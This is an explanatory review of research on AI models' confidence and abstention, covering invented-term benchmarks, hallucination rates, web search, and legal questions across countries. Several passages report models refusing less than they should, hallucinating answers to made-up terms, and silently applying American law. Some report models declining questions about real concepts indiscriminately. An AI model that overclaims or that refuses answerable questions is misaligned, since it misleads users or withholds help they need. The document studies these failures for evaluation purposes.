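
### Does confidence cause abstention?

A model might abstain because its confidence is low, or because it has learned that certain kinds of question usually call for "I don't know". Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tried to separate these explanations. They rewrote difficult factual questions as multiple choice with four options and measured each model's confidence when it could not abstain. They then added a fifth option, to abstain, and warned the models that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

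GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly when it had to choose an answer. When a fifth option allowed it to abstain, it did so on 56.6% of them. Its earlier confidence predicted these abstentions far better than did the question's difficulty, wording and topic, or the availability of relevant outside information. A 10-point increase in confidence made abstention about 12 points less likely, and the model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

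To test for causation, the researchers steered Google's Gemma 3 27B by altering its hidden states. They set the steering direction by taking the average difference between the hidden states for 25 questions the model had answered correctly with high confidence and 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence. On 500 other questions, the model abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% when pushed strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0% when pushed strongly towards high confidence. The pushes were at most 6% of the size of the hidden state, far smaller than those Ferrando and colleagues used, so it is less likely that the model's behaviour changed merely because the steering disrupted it.

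The researchers' definition of high confidence weakens the conclusion. They defined it as a large gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining, so a direction built from that gap may partly represent a preference for abstaining rather than doubt about the four real answers. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that about 67% of the effect came from confidence shifting between abstention and the real answers and 26% from a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision, but the 67% also includes the model's confidence in abstaining.

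The experiment also shows that this confidence can be only weakly related to whether an answer is correct. Abstaining on more than half of the questions raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the rest only from 63.7% to 69.1%. In Gemma, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62, and a probe on the hidden state did no better (0.59). Abstaining when confidence is low won't prevent an error if the model is confident about the wrong country's rule.

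Models don't always act on their confidence as users ask, either. When the researchers told GPT-4o to answer only above a given level of confidence, it was far too cautious. At 80% confidence, it abstained half the time even when the required level was only about 46%. Gemma rarely abstained under the same instruction until the researchers rephrased it. They left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions. A model can therefore have a usable signal and rarely act on it, and a small change in the instructions may alter how often it does.

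Kumaran and colleagues also asked the models to rate their answers in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings were worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they helped to predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities. The models' stated confidence correlated only moderately with the confidence in their probabilities (about 0.3 to 0.4), so findings about one don't necessarily apply to the other.

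### Surprise without expressed doubt

All the models discussed so far under abstention had some training as assistants. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model would express doubt without such training. They trained a 318-million-parameter model from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, the literary language that Chinese writers used until the early 20th century. They had the whole training text, so they could check what it contained.

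The researchers measured the model's surprise by its perplexity. A perplexity of 30 means that the model is as uncertain about each token, on average, as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely ones. Perplexity averaged 31.3 over 92 descriptions of real historical events, 74.7 for invented events, and 132.8 for real events with an invented detail, such as the poet Su Shi passing the imperial examination and presenting the art of flying. The full descriptions of real events appeared at most once in the training text, but some phrases in them were much more common. The phrases that the researchers checked from the invented events never appeared. So perplexity may reflect how familiar the phrases were as well as any knowledge of history.

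The surprise did not lead the model to express doubt more often. The researchers generated at least 30 continuations of each question and counted phrases such as "I do not know", which appeared in 3.5% of responses to unfamiliar questions and 8.3% of responses to familiar ones. The model had probably learned the phrase as a form of politeness, because officials in classical texts often begin with "this foolish minister does not know" and then answer in detail. The difference between the two rates is only suggestive, because it comes from seven snapshots of a single training run.

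Chen and colleagues repeated the tests on four English GPT-2 models and three Japanese ones. Of the eight models tested in total, all but the two smallest Japanese ones had higher perplexity on invented history than on real history. None of the eight expressed significantly more doubt about unfamiliar questions. The largest GPT-2 model completed a sentence about the population of Mars with a figure of 6.6 billion people.

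These models are poor stand-ins for a modern chatbot. The largest had about 1.6 billion parameters, and none was tuned as an assistant. The tests of expressed doubt were also small, with as few as ten questions per model. The results still support the narrower claim that learning to predict text can produce an internal difference between familiar and unfamiliar material without teaching a model to mention that difference. Assistant training has to teach that connection, and a later section describes how developers attempt it.

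Perplexity also has a weakness as a warning, because it depends heavily on how predictable the words are. For the largest GPT-2 model, the statement that Napoleon was the first person to send an email had a perplexity of 7.9, lower than the model's average of 10.2 for true statements about history. The claim is absurd, but sentences of the form "X was the first person to do Y" are common. An ordinary question about a landlord and a notice period would also have predictable words, whichever country's law applied.

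### When the case looks familiar

In *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this weakness by giving two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, more than 12,000 factual prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They divided the wrong answers by whether the model had drawn on what it had learned about the subject. "Chicago" would be an error of association, since Obama has strong links to Chicago but was born in Honolulu. The other errors were generic guesses, made when the model had learned little about the person.

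Detached errors differed from right answers inside the model. The subject's name produced weaker activity in the early layers, less information flowed from the name to the end of the prompt, and the model spread its probability over many possible answers. Errors of association resembled right answers on all three measures. Detectors that used the hidden states or attention could separate right answers from detached errors, but not reliably from errors of association.

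Some of this follows from how the researchers sorted the errors. They classed an error as one of association if it depended on the subject's internal representation, so these errors resembled right answers in that respect by definition. The definition did not guarantee that the final hidden states would also overlap, or that the model would be just as confident. The revised version of the paper, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), concludes more cautiously than the original title did that hidden states "primarily" reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned, rather than whether the answer is true.

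Among subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of Llama's answers were detached errors and 1% were errors of association. Among popular subjects, errors of association rose to 14%. Better coverage thus reduced the number of errors but made the remaining ones harder to detect.

A detector's average score can hide this problem. Llama made 7,381 detached errors and 1,406 errors of association, so 84% of its mistakes were detectable. Suppose a detector ranks right answers above detached errors 95% of the time and does no better than chance on errors of association. Its overall AUROC would be 0.84 × 0.95 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.88, which looks good, but the detector would be useless to anyone who received an error of association.

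A person who asks about a rare disease by name, or about udal tenure in Orkney, may well benefit from an internal signal, because the unusual term resembles the obscure names in these experiments. But a question about an ordinary tenancy contains no such term, and a model that has learned a lot about tenancies elsewhere could give another country's notice period, just as it produces "Chicago" for Obama. The same risk arises when a familiar word has a special local meaning that the question doesn't define.

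It is also unclear whether recognition works the same way in every language. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post, notes that Ferrando and colleagues tested their features only in English. In the post's experiments in Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering still worked on that false answer. The name was familiar enough for the model to answer, but what it had learned in Arabic was wrong.

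## How often do current models say that they do not know?

Users can't inspect a model's hidden states, and neither can most researchers when a company keeps the model private. Both groups have to judge the model's confidence from what it writes.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, measured two probabilities. P(True) is the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether an answer it has already proposed is correct. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability it gives, before proposing any answer, that it will answer a question correctly. Models trained to predict P(IK) did well on questions like those in the training set, but their predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds of task. This is a serious weakness for users with unusual problems, which probably don't resemble the training questions.

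### Reading confidence from the answers

The simplest method is to ask the model for a percentage along with its answer. Another is to ask the same question several times and count how many answers agree, on the assumption that a model that is guessing will guess differently each time. Counting is awkward when answers with the same meaning use different words, so semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, groups the answers by meaning first. In its simplest form it is

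H = −Σ p ln p,

where p is the share of answers in each group. Suppose that five attempts at a question about a deadline produce "14 days" twice, "two weeks", "a fortnight" and "one month". Four of the answers mean the same thing, so the shares are 0.8 and 0.2 and the entropy is 0.50. It would be 0 if all five agreed and 1.61 if all five differed.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared several confidence signals on 99 trivia questions, using DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Claude. P(True), which took a second request, scored 0.920 and 0.959. Agreement with three further answers was much weaker, at 0.765 and 0.790.

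Agreement may have done badly partly because three further answers allow only four possible scores. More samples would fix that, but they wouldn't help when a model repeats the same mistake, as one that applies Californian tenancy law to Denmark may well do. In four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight, all three further answers matched the wrong answer. Semantic entropy, which the comparison didn't include, would miss these errors too, because the answers don't vary.

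The AUROCs for stated confidence are good, but they are based on so few errors that another sample of questions could change them considerably. Both models also answered more than 90% of the questions correctly, so the test can't have included many facts that their training covered thinly.

The wording of the request also affects the confidence score. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for the model's confidence again, once in a paraphrase and once as the chance that the answer was wrong. Scores moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed 80%. A system that shows users only answers above that threshold would therefore show or withhold those answers depending on the phrasing.

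The percentages that models state may also partly reflect habits of writing. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, counted percentages in several kinds of text. "100%" was especially common in newspapers, which quote people expressing complete certainty, while "50%" was more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. Percentages that were common in these texts also tended to be common in the answers of six commercial models. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the rank correlations were only 0.06 to 0.47 (0 means no relation and 1 means the same order) and the texts were stand-ins for the models' training data, which the companies don't disclose.

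Ulmer and colleagues found a clearer effect of social context. They asked the models the same 250 trivia questions in imaginary settings, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect trying to dispel suspicion under interrogation. How well the models' confidence matched their accuracy varied drastically between settings. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent. But a distressed tenant who writes at length about a landlord also creates a social context, and a confidence percentage that shifts with the tone of the conversation would be hard to interpret.

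Few users ask a chatbot for its confidence as a percentage, so they depend on it to express uncertainty unprompted, which older chatbots rarely did. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review asked chatbots to identify news articles from short extracts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, used phrases such as "it's possible" in 7.5% of its responses, and never declined to answer.

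### Asking about things that do not exist

To test whether a model declines when it should, researchers need questions it can't answer. Invented concepts are convenient because nobody has to look up the right answer. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) contains 62,411 such concepts: 36,901 terms, such as names for diseases, and 25,510 entities, such as festivals and elections.

The researchers made the terms by changing real ones. A program blended parts of existing words, so that "enteric" and "macromolecule" became "entermolecule". It then replaced half the words in a real term with other real words or with blends, which turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". To make names for entities, it joined a common pattern, such as "Battle for" or "Methods in", to a rarer, more specific phrase from another name of the same kind. This produced "Battle for Wagner" and a conference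 called "Methods in Intelligent Human".

Finally, the researchers searched the open corpus Dolma for each name in four capitalisation styles and discarded every name they found. Some remaining names might still exist, particularly if coined after 2023. Two fluent English speakers rated the invented terms about as plausible and specific as rare real ones, but found the invented entities less specific. More than three quarters of the collection's terms are based on a single set of medical expressions. Only 725 are legal terms, such as "contempt bonis" and "reversion nullius".

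Jung and Gonen define the hallucination rate as the share of questions on which the model does not abstain. They used another model to classify each response as abstaining or not, after checking that its classifications agreed well with those of four people. The following rates are percentages for a sample of about 1,000 invented terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where did it originate? |
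|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8 | 35.0 | 2.3 | 15.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 72.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9 | 9.1 | 3.9 | 3.2 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always recognised that a term was doubtful when asked whether it existed, yet it answered 35% of questions about what the terms meant. Jung and Gonen suggest that asking what a term means presumes that it exists, and that models tend to accept what the user presumes. Most people ask questions this way, as when a tenant asks what a clause means without asking whether it exists.

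The presumption can't be the whole explanation, because a question about when a term originated also presumes that the term exists, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered only 2.3% of those questions. A meaning may be easier to guess than a date. Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is a real condition, so a model can work out a plausible meaning for the invented term "levamisole dermatitis", but nothing in the words suggests when it originated. Jung and Gonen make a similar point about questions on a term's uses or closest relatives, which also allow many plausible answers and also had high answer rates.

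The gap between questions about whether a concept exists and questions about what it means also depends on the kind of concept. For invented entities, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to abstain on 29.3% of existence questions and 28.6% of meaning questions, so asking directly whether the entity existed did not help. A name such as "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" contains only ordinary words and could easily be real.

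Larger or more specialised models do not consistently do better. In the Qwen 3 family, rates mostly fell as models grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, then rose again at 32 billion. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered 50.9% of questions about the meaning of invented terms, compared with 26.4% for the 8-billion version. This may be because a larger model stores more information from which to construct a plausible answer, but the experiments don't establish this.

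Extra training in medicine had mixed effects on how often models failed to abstain on questions about invented medical terms. The rate fell from 90.1% for Gemma 3 4B to 47.2% for MedGemma 4B, but rose from 66.8% for Mistral 7B to 76.0% for BioMistral 7B. SaulLM 7B, which has extra training in law, failed to abstain on 89.7% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 63.8% for the general Mistral model it is based on. Someone who chooses a legal model expecting it to recognise the limits of its subject may therefore be worse off than with a general one.

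Models trained to reason at length before answering did badly on everything except existence. But more reasoning didn't worsen GPT-OSS 20B's results. It answered 41.0% of questions about the meaning of terms at the medium reasoning setting, compared with 54.8% at the low setting. Some of that improvement could be an artefact, because the rates include only finished answers and the model often ran out of space at the medium setting. Jung and Gonen also didn't compare a reasoning model with the same model before its reasoning training, so other differences between the models could explain the reasoning models' high rates. *AbstentionBench*, which covers many kinds of unanswerable question, supports Jung and Gonen's interpretation. Its main result is that training models to reason makes them worse at abstaining.

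Abstaining doesn't guarantee an accurate response either. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses in which models had abstained, and 23 of them made specific claims about related concepts. They checked those claims against web sources and found that 11 of the 23 responses said something false or referred to something that doesn't exist. A chatbot could correctly tell a tenant that it has never heard of a rule and then misdescribe the rule it suggests instead.

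### Are invented concepts a good substitute for rare ones?

Users rarely ask about invented concepts, so Jung and Gonen also tested whether their results apply to real but obscure ones. They compared rare concepts, which appeared at most 15 times in the Dolma corpus, with common ones, which appeared at least 500 times. They calculated abstention rates in 64 settings, each combining one of eight models, one of four kinds of question, and either terms or entities. Abstention on invented concepts correlated at 0.755 with abstention on rare concepts, but only at 0.322 with abstention on common ones. Squaring these correlations shows that the rate for invented concepts accounts for about 57% of the variation in the rate for rare concepts and about 10% for common ones.

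The models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare concepts, for example by expressing uncertainty or suggesting that the user had made a typo. When a concept was common, they more often treated it as real but replied that it had no particular date or place.

This correlation is reasonable evidence that a model that tends to make things up about invented terms will also answer readily about obscure real ones. But it doesn't mean that the two rates are equal. A model could decline 60% of questions about invented terms and 20% about rare ones in one setting, then 40% and 10% in another, and the rates would still rise and fall together. The correlation also doesn't show whether the answers about rare concepts were right. Declining is always correct when a concept is invented, but declining a question about a rare disease that the model knows well deprives the user of a good answer.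 Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B declined most often on invented concepts, but they also tended to decline more on common ones, so some of their apparent caution was indiscriminate.

The comparison also covers only subjects with unusual names. No real legal term in the collection was rare enough to include, so the results provide little information about questions in ordinary words, such as one about a notice period.

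### Real facts that models may or may not know

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, uses real facts that some models know and others don't. A program wrote the original 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics, including law, health and software, and revised or removed ambiguous ones. The researchers then tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure the questions were hard enough. To answer one of them, a model must give the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models have no search tools, and their instructions are to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than a wrong answer.

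A separate model grades each response as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. The test's hallucination rate is

wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted),

which leaves out right answers altogether. It measures how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't have the right answer, so a rate of 70% doesn't mean that 70% of the model's answers are false. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. A guess improves it, on average, only if the guess is more likely to be right than wrong, whereas a test that counts only right answers rewards any guess at all.

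When the test first appeared, GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, at 39%. GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%, or about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions, despite the instruction to abstain. A model that declined every question would have ranked fourth, because only three of the 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones.

The leading models have improved greatly since then. The current version of the benchmark has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and leaves out those that had become too easy. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones, per 100 questions) of 46. This means it answers 22% of questions wrongly, and either declines the other 10% or gets them partly right. Its hallucination rate is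 about 69%, because it gives a wrong answer to 22 of every 32 questions that it doesn't get fully right.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score (the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong), at 54. Its hallucination rate is only 11%, meaning that it gives wrong answers to 11% of the questions it doesn't get fully right. Together, these figures imply that out of 100 questions, it gets about 58.5 right and 4.5 wrong, and it declines or gets partly right the other 37.

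About 24% of Claude's definite answers are wrong, compared with 7% of Gemini's. Per 100 questions, Claude gives 9.5 more right answers than Gemini but also 17.5 more wrong ones, so Gemini is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. For a tenant deciding whether to withhold rent, a wrong answer probably does far more harm than that.

A model can also have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but its net score isn't among the top three, so it must answer fewer than half of the questions correctly and give a full answer to few of the others. The hallucination rate also puts knowledgeable models at a slight disadvantage, because it excludes every question they get right and the questions left are harder.

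How readily a model declines to answer can change sharply from one version to the next, and a newer, more capable version is not always more likely to admit that it does not know. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate on the older set of questions fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model became more cautious while its accuracy rose by four points. On the same questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rise from 63.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 72.6% for its successor, Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 gave about two more right answers and about two more wrong ones per 100 questions, which left its net score unchanged.

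These are the best available figures on how often leading models decline to answer, but the conditions are more favourable than in ordinary use. People seldom tell a chatbot that they would rather have no answer than a wrong one. The questions also include every detail needed to identify a single right answer, such as the version of a programming language or the year of a judgment. A model can therefore do well without having to notice that the answer depends on a country, a contract or a date that the user hasn't mentioned.

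### Does web search remove the problem?

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. Jung and Gonen noticed that searching often helps commercial chatbots abstain on invented concepts, probably because the search finds nothing. Rare but real subjects are harder, because the search may find a few pages, and a model that learned little about the subject in training may still misreport them. In languages other than English, a search may find too little even about things that exist, so the model may abstain when it shouldn't. Some organisations, for instance in health care and national security, can't let a model search the web, for privacy or safety reasons.

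Search improves accuracy on factual questions, especially for models that know less. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives scores for three older models on separate tests with and without search. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% without search and 73.2% with it, GPT-5 scored 55.8% and 77.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and 83.8%. The two tests use different questions, so the differences don't measure the benefit of search exactly. Still, the gap between the best and worst of these models was 46 points without search and only 11 with it, which suggests that search makes up for much of what a model doesn't know.

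*HalluHard* (2026) makes a more direct comparison on tasks closer to real use. It consists of 950 multi-turn conversations on law, medicine, research and programming. A judge model with web search checks the claims in each response by following its citations and reading the sources in full, including PDFs. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and in just over 30% with it. GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search also did so in around 30%. Both models are about a year old. The rates can't be compared directly with those from AA-Omniscience, where the questions are short and a model can protect its score by declining to answer.

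Search therefore roughly halved the errors in these conversations, but nearly a third of cases still contained one. The length of a conversation also matters, because an early mistake can carry over into later turns. Search helps only if the model searches for the right thing. If a tenant writes in English and doesn't mention Denmark, the model has little reason to search for Danish law, and the pages it finds may accurately describe another country's rules.

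## What happens when the answer depends on local law or an institution's own rules?

A tenant who asks about a notice period without naming a country leaves the model to pick one. Naming the country settles which law applies, but the model may have learned little of that law. Contracts and university regulations add another difficulty when they give an ordinary word a special meaning. All of these questions can look normal, unlike the invented terms in PHANTOMBENCH.

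### When the user does not name the place

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested which country's rules a model uses when the question doesn't specify one. They wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" and "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", and left out the names of countries, agencies and statutes. A bilingual researcher prepared each prompt in English and Mandarin Chinese. Seven models, four from American developers and three from Chinese ones, answered every prompt three times, once with no added instruction, once with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and once with an instruction to give only one answer. One bilingual annotator read all 2,520 responses without knowing which model had produced them and recorded whose rules each one mainly used.

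The table combines the seven models. Each row covers 420 responses, and the figures are percentages.

| Language and instruction | US rules | Chinese rules | Rules of one other place | Several places | General principles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no instruction | 23.6 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 46.2 | 25.5 |
| English, one answer only | 74.5 | 0.7 | 16.0 | 0.5 | 8.3 |
| Chinese, no instruction | 1.0 | 51.0 | 0.2 | 12.4 | 35.5 |
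| Chinese, one answer only | 2.4 | 53.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 42.9 |

When the prompt was in English and included no extra instruction, the models usually compared several countries or kept to general principles rather than choosing one country. An instruction to be helpful and concise changed little, but an instruction to give one answer tripled the share of responses based on American rules. When the prompt was in Chinese, about half of the responses used Chinese rules with or without the instruction to give one answer. That instruction mostly turned comparisons between countries into general explanations.

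The prompt's language mattered more than the developer's nationality. When the models had to give one answer in English, those from Chinese developers used American rules 81% of the time, compared with 70% for American developers' models. All seven models used Chinese rules more often in Chinese and American rules more often in English, though to different degrees. Across all three conditions, GPT-5.4 based 25% of its English answers on American rules, and Gemini 3 Flash based 54% of its English answers on them.

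Training text is a plausible reason. Wang and Suresh point out that much English web text comes from American contexts, so a phrase such as "income tax" often appears near the names of American institutions. If they are right, the training text's coverage of each country affects which law a model assumes as well as how well it knows each law. But the experiment can't distinguish this explanation from others, such as the influence of American raters in later training or hidden instructions that a company adds to its models.

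The 74.5% figure is also an upper limit on how often the models assumed American law without saying so. A response that opened with "In the United States" got the same label as one that quoted American rules without naming the country, even though those words would have warned a Danish reader. The study also had no label for responses that asked where the user lived, so it doesn't show how often models asked.

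The prompts differ from a real user's case because they are noun phrases rather than questions, and a real conversation usually gives more context and allows follow-up. The labelling seems reasonably reliable, since a second person relabelled 150 responses and agreed with 83% of the original labels. But nobody measured whether users noticed the wrong country's rules or acted on them. The results also cover only two languages, and Danish is a much better clue to the relevant law than English. A foreign student in Copenhagen who writes in English doesn't give the model that clue.

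Wang and Suresh recommend that a model ask for the user's location or state at the start of its answer which place it has assumed. They acknowledge that frequent requests for clarification slow the conversation and may burden newcomers and international students who don't know the local terms. An answer that covers many countries is hard to read. The burden of a question probably depends on what the model asks. Most people can name their country immediately, but a tenant asked what type of tenancy they hold may need to find the lease and work out what it means. Stating the assumed place avoids this delay, but it helps only if the user reads the statement and realises that it refers to somewhere else.

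Questions from real users produced American defaults less often. For *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) collected 3,077 questions that people had put to chatbots and used them to evaluate GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Under one criterion, US bias, a response fails if it defaults to American laws, institutions, norms or framing when the question does not explicitly indicate a place. The failure rate was 9.1% without web search and 13.1% with it. Search significantly reduced failures for Gemini but not for the other two models.

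The 9% doesn't measure the risk for someone with a legal problem. Only 247 of the questions were about law, and many of the others, such as one about foods high in protein, have the same answer everywhere. The rate among questions whose answers depend on place may be much higher. A model did the judging, and in a check against human labels it missed about a quarter of the failures across the criteria. All the questions were in English.

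Even a user who names a country may not have been specific enough. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, on subjects that included voter ID and asylum support. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found that when rules differed between the four nations of the United Kingdom, several models presented the rules of one part as if they applied everywhere. Which? tested six AI tools and found that their advice often ignored legal differences between parts of the country, according to DIGIT, a technology news site.

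Models rarely decline such questions, according to *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 models on 22,066 question-and-answer pairs built from the British government's website. The models' answers were long and varied a great deal in accuracy. Rarely declining isn't a fault in itself here, because the website contains an answer to every question, and the researchers think it forms an important part of models' training text. But because accuracy varied so much, a reader can't assume that a long answer states the rule correctly. The Open Data Institute, which led the work, wants models in public services to be open about uncertainty.

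### When the model knows the place but little of its law

In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) named a city in every question, so the models did not have to guess the location. They took 100 posts from a legal advice forum on Reddit, 25 each on housing, employment, family matters, and crime or traffic, and rewrote them as short scenarios without local terms. In one, a tenant has still not got their deposit back 45 days after the lease ended. The researchers set every scenario in Los Angeles, London and Sydney in turn. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which powered popular chatbots in late 2024, to answer the question, cite the exact legal provision and summarise it. Two qualified lawyers then compared the summaries with the law.

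The hallucination rate in this study is the share of all responses whose summary differed from the cited provision in any essential respect. It was 45% for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. The rate for major errors alone was 24%, 37% and 46%. The rest were minor errors, which a user might never notice. On the Los Angeles deposit question, for example, one model correctly gave the limit as 21 days but cited the wrong subsection.

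In Sydney, the models' hallucination rate was 41% on employment and 79% on housing, compared with 43% and 55% in Los Angeles. Australian employment law is mainly federal, while each state has its own tenancy law. Of the responses that cited the federal Fair Work Act, 39% contained an error. The models cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales 32 times, and every response citing it contained an error. Ross's test of newer chatbots also found mistakes about tenancies in that state.

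Thin coverage in the training text would explain this pattern, because people across Australia write about the Fair Work Act, while few people outside a state have much reason to write about its tenancy act. But Curran and colleagues had no access to the training text, so they could not count how often each act appeared. The way a place organises its law may also matter. California gathers much of its law into a few large codes, so the models cited only 37 different laws for Los Angeles, compared with 62 for Sydney and 78 for London. This can't be the whole explanation, since London had the most scattered law and still had fewer errors than Sydney.

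Agreement between the models' answers did give some information about errors in this test. Curran and colleagues asked every question ten times and counted how many of the responses were identical to the most common one. The more responses matched, the fewer errors there were, with a rank correlation of −0.89 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relation). That figure overstates the signal because it compares ten groups of responses rather than individual ones. For GPT-4o alone the correlation was −0.60, too weak to be statistically significant with so few groups.

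An older study of American case law helps to explain when agreement is informative. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 on 15,000 randomly chosen federal cases, 5,000 from each of three levels of court. The models made the fewest errors about the Supreme Court and the most about the district courts, where most federal cases begin. When asked for a case's citation, meaning the volume and page where the decision appears, GPT-3.5 was wrong for 71% of Supreme Court cases, 94% of court of appeals cases and 99.6% of district court cases. Among Supreme Court cases, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 made far fewer errors on roughly the most prominent tenth, with prominence measured by citations between cases. These models are long out of date, but the newer tests of trivia and of Australian law also found more errors on obscure material.

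Dahl and colleagues estimated a model's confidence by sampling ten more answers and counting how many matched its original one. All three models were overconfident, with an expected calibration error of 7 percentage points for PaLM 2, 11 for GPT-3.5 and 45 for Llama 2. They conclude that calibration was worse for lower courts, but their figures for individual tasks are more mixed. On citations, GPT-3.5's calibration error was 6.9 points for the Supreme Court and only 4.3 for the district courts. Since it got 0.4% of the district court citations right, its average confidence there must have been below 5%. It gave a different volume and page almost every time, which correctly indicated that it was guessing.

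When the task was to name the judge who wrote an opinion, the models instead repeated certain names. Llama 2 named Justice Story far too often, and PaLM 2 did the same with Justice McLean. Dahl and colleagues attribute the large calibration errors on this task to the models' tendency to fall back on the best-known names. A model that keeps making the same guess gives consistent answers even though it doesn't know the right one. There is probably an obvious guess for a notice period too, though not for a page number.

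*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) checked the legal provisions that models cited in their answers. Across the models, 53.2% of the provisions were correct, 45.2% were real but wrong, and 1.6% did not exist. A human team confirmed each judgment. The newest models did better than those of 2024 on structured questions but still fell short of professional standards on open legal analysis. Because the benchmark covers only one country, it can't separate errors caused by sparse training data on Colombian law from those caused by the general difficulty of legal analysis.

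The models rarely invented laws in Colombia or in the three-city test, where only 0.5% of responses cited a law that doesn't exist. In nearly all the errors, they misdescribed or misapplied real laws, so a user who checks only that a cited law exists will catch very few of them. Similarly, the decision Skilling traced in the Scottish rent case was real but irrelevant.

A model may get Colombian or Danish law wrong because it doesn't know the local rule or because it applies another country's rule, and most tests don't distinguish the two. *CrossLex* (2026) makes this possible by using multiple-choice questions about the same legal issues under the laws of China, California and Germany, with wrong options designed around particular mistakes. Some wrong options state another jurisdiction's rule, while others stretch a rule too far or cite the wrong authority. A model that picks the Californian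 rule for a German worker has confused two jurisdictions, and training it on more German law may not be enough if it doesn't also learn when to use that law.

None of these studies covers a jurisdiction like Denmark, which has about six million people and writes its law in a language with few speakers. Curran and colleagues expect error rates to be higher still in such places. The results for New South Wales make that a reasonable guess, but nobody can estimate how much higher from data on three large English-speaking cities.

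### When a familiar word has a local meaning

Institutions often make their own rules by defining words. A contract, a set of university regulations or a technical manual may give an ordinary word a narrow meaning on one page and then use it without comment on many others. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) studied what a model does when it reads one of those other pages without the definition.

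The main example comes from a real distribution agreement. One clause requires the distributor to report any unauthorised use of the "Trademarks", which the agreement defines elsewhere as the names listed in Exhibit A. If the distributor discovers another company trading under a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list, the duty to report doesn't cover it. Read without the definition, the clause seems to require a report, because a trademark owner would ordinarily want to hear about a confusing imitation. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra answered wrongly when it saw only the reporting clause and correctly when it also saw the definition.

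A lawyer might have noticed the capital letter, because contracts normally capitalise the terms they define. But the capital letter doesn't show what the definition is. Software that searches a long document and shows the model a few passages often leaves the definition out. In Wu and Xiao's experiments with contracts, the retrieved passages included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time.

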